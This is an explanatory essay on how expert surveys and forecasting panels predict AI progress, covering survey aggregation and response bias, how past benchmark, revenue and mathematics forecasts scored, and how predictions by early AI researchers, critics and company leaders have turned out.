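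The date attributed to a survey respondent can depend on the curve an analyst fits to her answers. Suppose she puts the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 10% within 10 years, 20% within 20 years and 35% within 50 years. To estimate when she would put it at 50%, the analyst has to extend the curve beyond her answers. If her probability keeps rising at the rate it rose between years 20 and 50, half a percentage point a year, it reaches 50% after 80 years. A lognormal curve through her last two answers flattens out over time and reaches 50% after about 108 years. The two estimates differ by 28 years, and the analyst can't tell from her answers which is right.

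Now suppose three respondents have these views:

| Respondent | Chance of HLMI within 20 years | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10 |
| B | 30% | 40 |
| C | 25% | 60 |
| Average chance | 50% | |

Averaging the curves gives a 50% chance within 20 years, while taking the middle respondent's date gives 40 years. Respondent A's near certainty halves the estimate, even though the other two both think HLMI will probably take at least 40 years. Both methods are valid. A reader who trusts the three equally should believe the average, while the median describes a typical respondent. But news reports usually present the averaged date as what "researchers think", which sounds more like a description of the typical respondent.

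An averaged curve also shows when respondents expect probabilities other than 50% to be reached. The peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 survey, by Korzekwa and others, reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For occupations, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116. A government that planned only around the 50% dates would overlook the 10% chance that respondents, as a group, gave to HLMI arriving within about four years.

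### Who replied in 2024

For the latest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, compared with 15% in the 2023 survey. It analyzed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

Such rates are normal for large surveys. Grace cites an analysis by Hamilton (2003) of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for lists of more than 20,000 people was around 10%. A normal rate can still produce a misleading result if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Half of the replies, roughly speaking, put HLMI before 2042. If only 30% of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, then the share among everyone invited would be

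0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 30% = 32%

and the true median would be later than 2042, perhaps by many years. There is no evidence of a difference that large, but the replies alone can't rule it out.

AI Impacts tries to limit nonresponse bias by paying respondents, sending many reminders and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The organization also looked up details about people who hadn't replied. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of those invited. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than others. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the overall HLMI forecast slightly earlier.

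Most of Grace's defense concerns the questions about extinction, because critics have suggested that people worried about AI are more eager to take part. Her best evidence against this is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk, 5%, as everyone else. This is a good answer to the criticism about risk, but it doesn't show whether researchers who expect fast progress are more likely to open an email about the future of AI progress.

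The 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, according to Portfolio, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. The effect on the median may be small. Suppose frontier researchers should make up a tenth of the sample, the survey missed all of them, and every one expects HLMI before 2042. Adding them would raise the share who expect it by then from 50% to 55%. That would make the median earlier, but probably not as early as the late 2020s. Their absence matters more if they know things that other researchers don't, because a survey gives every respondent's answer the same weight.

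The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. It collected them in December 2024, so no respondent had seen METR's evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research or any of the models released in 2025 and 2026.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the source of the 2050 forecast for AGI, asks the same panel new questions every few weeks or months. This makes it easier to tell whether a change in the panel's forecast means that people have changed their minds. Each AI Impacts survey, by contrast, has a largely new set of volunteers.

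The Forecasting Research Institute recruited LEAP's 339 experts for their positions and standing in several professions, whereas AI Impacts writes to every author it can find at its chosen publication venues. At launch, the LEAP panel included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members, about 6% of the panel, worked at one of five leading AI companies. The institute also recruited superforecasters and members of the public for comparison.

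More than half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists. This helps with questions about jobs and regulation, but the panel's "median expert" may never have trained a large model. The institute reported no systematic difference between the forecasts of its four professional groups, which suggests that the balance between academics and industry staff has little effect on the results. But people at frontier companies make up only about a quarter of the industry group, so their views could still differ from everyone else's.

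*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed roughly half of the total variation in forecasts to experts' own uncertainty and roughly half to disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, a range that reflected both would be about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as wide as a typical expert's own range. Someone who asks a single panelist, even one who is honest about being unsure, will therefore underestimate how uncertain the panel is as a whole.

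Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. According to Portfolio, the public forecast less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

However, AI experts did not always expect the fastest progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

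### The dispute over three scenarios

One LEAP result shows how easily a reader, or even the people running a survey, can misread an answer. The institute described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform anything. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario falls between these two.

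*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, originally reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader objected that the panelists had answered a different question. The institute had asked them to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario, once 2030 was over, as the closest match to what had happened. The institute corrected the announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panelists to choose "rapid".

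The institute asked about its panelists' votes because it can count them, whereas no official statistic will record whether AI progress was "rapid". But a scenario's predicted share of the votes isn't the same as its probability of coming first. Suppose an expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", 28% "slow" and 49% "moderate". She thinks there is no chance that "rapid" will come first. Another expert might be certain that the panel will be unanimous but unsure which scenario it will choose. If he expects a 23% share for "rapid" on average, he thinks it has a 23% chance of coming first.

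An expected share of 23% is therefore compatible with any probability from zero to 46% that "rapid" gets at least half the votes. The upper limit would require a 46% chance that exactly half the panel chooses "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody does. Panelists will choose the closest of three descriptions, so a vote for "rapid" won't necessarily mean that AI has cured cancer. The original wording gave readers a probability for a set of specific achievements, but the panel had not provided one.

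The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, because it asked panelists directly for a probability.

### Whether scaling is enough

People who doubt the developers often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). The survey received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Of the respondents, 76% considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

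This is evidence against the view that more data and computing power will be enough to reach AGI. Its strength depends on what respondents counted as a current approach. A researcher who thinks language models need one modest addition could have answered "very unlikely", and so could one who thinks, like LeCun, that they are the wrong starting point. Developers also keep changing their methods, so a company could reach AGI without proving either researcher wrong.

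The question doesn't mention dates, so a respondent who thinks a new idea is necessary might expect it next year or in fifty years. The 76% figure is therefore compatible with AI Impacts' median of 2042, which leaves the field more than fifteen years to find one.

A more recent poll asked both when AGI would arrive and whether it required a breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the respondents, 66% thought that such a system already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% thought that reaching AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. These add up to about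 118%, so at least 18% gave both answers. Holding both views is consistent for someone who expects the breakthrough soon, and contradictory only for someone who thinks AGI already exists, as 22.3% did. The sample is too small to say much about researchers in general.

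## How accurate have expert panels and forecasting tournaments been about AI?

Nobody can yet check the survey forecasts of when HLMI or AGI will arrive. But researchers and forecasters have also made narrower predictions about test scores, particular tasks and company revenue, and enough of the outcomes are now known to judge how accurate those predictions were.

### The 2016 milestones

In its first survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a best-selling novel. In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the median answers. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the researchers expected and six had come late or not at all, so the group seemed neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall. The researchers expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and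 Alexander gives the same year for the achievement.

Alexander calls this kind of grading hard and subjective. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether software already transcribes speech as well as a human does. The totals also depend on how strictly the grader reads the dates. Alexander's table seems to list eight late milestones if delays of six months or a year count as late.

The date of the grading matters more. In 2023, a milestone that researchers had placed in 2026 could already count as early, but not yet as late. All six of the early milestones were among the fifteen with a median date of 2026, ten years after the forecast, and the other nine of those were still open. Nine more milestones had dates of 2022 or before, and AI reached only one of them on time (winning at poker) and the other eight late or not at all. The researchers were too optimistic about nearly everything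 they expected within six years and too pessimistic about at least six of the milestones they placed ten years away, so the even score does not mean that their errors were random.

AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and the answers were much less accurate. By Alexander's grading, AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023, all of them before the new median dates. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before the survey began. The program Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027.

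ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five milestones that respondents had put between four and ten years away. Respondents might have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about things AI could already do, but that doesn't explain their errors on these five. They were also poor at guessing the order in which AI would reach the milestones, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

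Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, and would choose the same number whenever someone asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates would have moved six years later if all respondents did this, and not at all if they had held to a settled view. The median shift was three years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group's success with history essays was partly luck, because "about seven years" was the right answer in 2016 but badly wrong in 2022.

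### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with incentives for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

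| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

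A probability of 20% isn't necessarily a bad forecast, because a question that splits the possible scores into many narrow ranges leaves little probability for any one of them. Comparing the columns is more informative. In every case, experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The institute also reports that scores on all three benchmarks were well above what participants expected.

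Across all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The questions on climate technology help explain why the experts did better on AI but not overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year, against median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

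Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Tetlock got the same result with political experts, but the institute cautions that many of its questions suited such rules because they concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which made it slightly better than the no-change rule but not better than the trend rule.

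Forecasts on Metaculus, where thousands of volunteers compete and the site gives more weight to those with good records, also suggest that AI is hard to forecast. Alexander cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a formula that estimates an event's probability from how often it has happened before. Metaculus was more accurate than the formula both overall and on AI questions, but its advantage on AI questions was about 70% as large as its overall advantage. The AI questions on the site may have been harder than the others.

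### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Most of the experts and superforecasters of 2022 did not think AI was about to transform the world. The website AI Digest attracted a very different group when it invited forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of its 421 forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

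The last column of the table covers the people who gave a range as well as a single number. They were supposed to be 80% sure that their range would contain the outcome, so about 80% of the ranges should have done so.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
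| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

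The benchmark medians are good, especially since most of the scores rose a long way. The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck, though. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which by the company's own measurement raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward, so the low and high forecasts offset each other in the final median.

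Some forecasters underestimated Cybench scores because they expected companies to withhold high ones, which might suggest that their models could help criminals. Forecasters did worse on similar questions about how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for model autonomy, and 30% that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. OpenAI raised all three ratings, and the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

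The revenue forecast was the least accurate, even though these forecasters expected faster progress than almost anyone. Its starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but that doesn't explain the whole error. Epoch AI puts combined revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling from $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

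Forecasters who thought HLMI would arrive by 2030 did no better than the rest on the five benchmarks, even though progress that year was rapid. The average score was −0.014 for people with dates of 2030 or earlier and +0.059 for people with later dates, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference of this size would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but people who agree about next year's benchmark results can still disagree about when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks have to do with it. A good record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about which group has the better date for HLMI.

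### Panel questions that AI has already overtaken

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel began in mid-2025, and AI has already passed several levels the panel forecast for the end of 2026 or later. In November and December 2025, the panelists predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast.

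According to a comment beneath the institute's report, the score came from only 15 problems, which makes the result less dramatic. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the gap between the forecast for 2026 and the result amounts to about three problems, though the direction of the miss is still clear.

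Todd (2026), a member of the panel, did the most recent scoring of it in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, comparing eighteen months of forecasts with events up to October. He forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest forecasters, a self-selected group of mostly junior enthusiasts, made their forecasts months before the panel did, and their median was almost exactly right for 2025. They did better on this question than the panel, whose members the institute chose for their standing.

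The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon was also low. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged this when a model came close to the median forecast for the end of the year before the survey had closed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, according to Todd, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

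Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a finding that nearly everyone was too cautious supports what he had already published. He includes his own misses, though, most of which underestimated progress. A more serious problem, which also affected the 2016 milestones, is that someone scoring a December forecast in October can already tell if it was too low, but not if it was too high. Early results from a panel like LEAP will therefore overstate the share of underestimates. This doesn't explain away a score of 94% where most people expected less than 32%, but it is a reason to treat the share of forecasts that were "too low" as provisional.

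### Mathematics

Researchers' largest measured forecasting error concerns mathematics. In 2016, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave 2066 as the date when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. In the December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. People had solved only one of those seven problems since the Clay Mathematics Institute named them in 2000.

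The date of 2054 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. It is twelve years after the same researchers' date for HLMI, which by definition includes the ability to do mathematical research. It is also exactly thirty years after the survey. Alexander mentions a joke called Platt's law, which says that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away.

On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that the speed can become infinite. About 10,000 AI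 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute to the argument. The proof applies an outside force to the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

This counts only if the proof is right. OpenAI released it both in ordinary mathematical writing and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. If the check succeeds, people only need to confirm that the statement at the top of the code is the problem they wanted solved. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written paper do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says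 its models may have found two different proofs.

The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and be generally accepted, so it can't make a formal decision before late 2028. In early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, reported that people had not yet verified the Navier–Stokes proof with as much confidence as a more recent one. So the claim is probably correct, but it lacks the human review that mathematicians normally require.

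With the more recent proof, the assessment of the forecasts depends less on OpenAI. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the organization that develops Lean and the group that supports its mathematical library examined the statement and the proof, and certified both as correct the next day. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Nobody has yet read the whole argument, and Alpöge says he doesn't fully understand the parts Claude supplied.

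OpenAI has also claimed to have solved half of a third Millennium problem. In October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists whom the company had convened accepted the result in November, though they said they did not claim to fully understand the written version. The second half of the problem remains open.

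How badly these forecasts missed depends on the question. Alpöge chose the overall approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so a strict judge might not say that AI solved it. The LEAP panel's question avoids that dispute because it also counts problems that AI "substantially" helps to solve. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Events with a 10% chance do happen, and a quarter of the panel had given at least a 50% chance by 2030. The median date of 2054 in the 2024 survey means that at least half of the researchers thought the problem would more likely than not take three decades, when it took less than two years. They may still have thought a solution by 2026 was possible.

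Todd, who had given a similar event a 7% chance by the end of 2027, offers one reason for the error. He had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Automated proof checking may have narrowed that gap, because a model can try thousands of arguments and the proof checker Lean will reject every one that contains a false step. That makes mathematics unusually favorable to AI, so the forecasting error is weaker evidence about fields such as medicine or law, where no program can immediately check a model's answer.

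### Where forecasters were too low and where they were not

The claim that experts underestimate AI holds fairly well for benchmarks. Forecasts from the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel were both too low. The AI Digest forecasters were close on three of five benchmarks, far too low on Cybench and somewhat too low on OSWorld. Their only clear overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, by seven points. Revenue forecasts were too low in both surveys that asked for them.

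It fits other subjects badly. The AI Digest forecasters expected the share of Americans who regard technology as the country's main problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about 50%. Epoch AI notes that some had expected job losses or safety fears to draw wide public attention within the year. Most forecasters also expected little effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been no sizable effect. AI companies' revenue is soaring, but it can multiply several times before it makes much difference to national output, because even $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of the American economy.

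There is also evidence that some forecasts of AI's practical abilities have been too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares projections of the time horizon with data released by OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He concludes that both the AI Futures Project's original scenario and simple extensions of METR's trend greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete in real work. He finds that the horizon inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either projection implied. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, while real research is messier. A forecaster could therefore underestimate METR's published measurements while overestimating AI's ability to do the work they are supposed to represent.

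Surveys have collected far fewer numerical forecasts about real work than about benchmarks, partly because benchmark forecasts are so easy to check. The AI100 panel's 2026 report, as described by Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, says that few people predicted where AI would be today. That is fair for test scores and mathematics, but anyone who forecast in 2022 that the economy would stay much the same has so far been right.

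### How much a run of misses proves

Forecasters were too low on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, the Olympiad, LiveCodeBench Pro, FrontierMath and the time horizon. These seven failures are related because the questions overlap heavily. The same few companies build the models that set the records, and a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too. Todd attributes many of his own errors to a single uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were all too low, but they would all have been too high if it had stopped.

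Statisticians can estimate how much such questions are worth. Suppose that n questions have equally variable errors and that the correlation between any two errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average error is then as uncertain as it would be with this many unrelated questions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation were 0.7, to pick a number for illustration, four questions would provide about as much information as 1.3 unrelated ones. Forty would provide as much as 1.4, and no number of questions could provide more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Another benchmark from the same years adds almost no information about who forecasts well.

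This changes how much credit the experts should get for beating the superforecasters in 2022. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four AI outcomes gives likelihood ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios could be multiplied, and the results would favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If the four questions carry only as much information as 1.3 independent ones, the combined ratio is closer to 4 to 1. That is still a modest reason to trust those experts somewhat more about benchmarks. However, anyone who habitually predicted fast progress would have looked skillful during this period.

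The tournament is even less useful for the long-run questions that matter most. The institute found correlations all close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so readers can't use that accuracy to decide whether to believe the high estimates or the low ones.

Better evidence will come from questions that cover a longer period and from years in which progress changes speed. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favor the experts by nine to one, but a no would barely distinguish the two groups.

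## How have the predictions of company leaders and prominent critics turned out?

Company leaders and well-known critics choose what to predict and seldom attach a probability. Their records are therefore harder to score than those of panels, which researchers can score as a group because all members answer the same questions. But the leaders' and critics' records go back much further than any panel's, almost to the start of AI research.

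### Simon and Dreyfus

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote some of the first AI programs. In November 1957, Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that the two of them expected four things to happen within ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", in the full wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

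None of these predictions had clearly come true by 1967. The chess prediction took forty years instead of ten. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) notes. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, a computer had discovered an important theorem by 2026 at the latest. The music prediction is still hard to grade because Simon and Newell didn't say which critics had to approve. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon mentioned a "competent judge" who found the results aesthetically interesting.

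Simon admitted that there were still very few successful programs. One could tell the letter O from the letter A, and another, which he and Newell had helped write, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Simon and Newell based their forecast on a handful of such programs and on how fast the field was moving.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, believed that early successes had misled AI researchers into thinking that harder activities were just more complicated versions of easy ones. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that programmers could reproduce only two of them. The others, he wrote, "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and the only existing prototype of such a computer was the human brain.

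Hubert Dreyfus was right that the predicted dates were far too early. He was also right about the main method of the time, which was to write down knowledge as explicit rules, and by the 1980s some researchers in robotics and neural networks had accepted parts of his view. He was less accurate about what computers couldn't do. He mocked chess programs, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old, and then lost to a program himself, though he protested that he had never said a computer couldn't play chess. In a hostile draft reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert reports that Dreyfus also claimed no digital computer could be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough for ping-pong, which robots have since played against people.

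Dreyfus's larger error was to underestimate digital computers. Neural networks, which run on digital hardware, learn from examples without explicit rules and now do many things he thought no one could program. He did not anticipate that researchers would abandon the methods he was attacking, as the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* points out. A critic can be right that a method will fail and still be wrong about the field, because researchers can change methods. Dreyfus also gave no dates for the abilities he doubted, so he could not be wrong about timing as Simon was.

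### Hinton, Musk, Altman and Amodei

In 2016, when Hinton worked for both Google and the University of Toronto, he said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that has two AI models check its verdicts, counts the prediction as a miss. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024.

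Hinton's advice was bad, because anyone who followed it stayed out of a profession that is now short of workers. But his forecast was about how well software would perform, which employment figures don't measure. Hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better, because radiologists do other work too and doctors may order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. The forecast was clearly wrong if "do better" meant doing a radiologist's whole job. If it meant reading certain kinds of image, someone would have to compare software with radiologists on those images in 2021.

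Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata, a blogger who grades a collection of AI predictions each year on LessWrong, marked this "mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He defined it as "smarter than any human at anything", which is arguably a higher bar. The new forecast also moved the deadline back a year, to the end of 2026. If "probably" meant 70% and the first forecast is counted as false, its Brier score is 0.49. "For sure" means 100%, so the second forecast will score 1, the worst possible, if it is wrong.

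Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger also marks this prediction as missed, which is too harsh on the first half, because programmers did start working with agents. Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), although agents for everyday errands such as booking trips struggled to attract users. There is much less evidence that agents changed companies' total output in 2025. Altman also wrote "may", which allows for either outcome.

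Some statements are even harder to prove wrong. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman's remark that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", which no later event could contradict. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which might mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

Amodei's most famous forecast is more precise. In March 2025, he said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026.

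He didn't say whose code he meant, but he was answering a question about jobs, which suggests he meant code in general. If so, he was almost certainly wrong. jessicata graded the forecast false and guessed that AI wrote less than 90% of the code even at big technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made a more modest forecast about his own company. He guessed in 2025 that AI would be writing most of the code for some of Meta's AI projects in 12 to 18 months.

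A more generous reading limits the forecast to Anthropic. Amodei later claimed that AI was already writing 90% of the code there and at some companies it works with, but his fuller remarks showed that this was not true of Anthropic as a whole. In June 2026 the company reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. So even at Anthropic, whose staff have strong reasons to use Claude and the easiest access to it, the forecast apparently had not come true eight months after its deadline. However, anyone who dismissed it as hype would have been further off, because Claude's share had risen from the low single digits before February 2025, by the company's own count.

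At the same event Amodei said, with 70 or 80 percent confidence, that within two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields. Readers can check that prediction, though perhaps not until 2029. An earlier prediction of his has held so far. Around 2019 he and his colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that models improved steadily with more data and computing power. They had measured this on models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and they predicted that it would continue when training cost billions. Amodei chose to tell this story about himself, but readers don't have to rely on his memory, because the researchers published their measurements in 2020.

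### Marcus and LeCun

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticized deep learning, the training of large neural networks, for more than a decade. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* opens with Hinton's advice about radiologists. Marcus argued that neural networks were too unreliable for jobs where mistakes have serious consequences, and that making them bigger would not be enough. He thought researchers would have to combine them with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as Simon and Newell's did.

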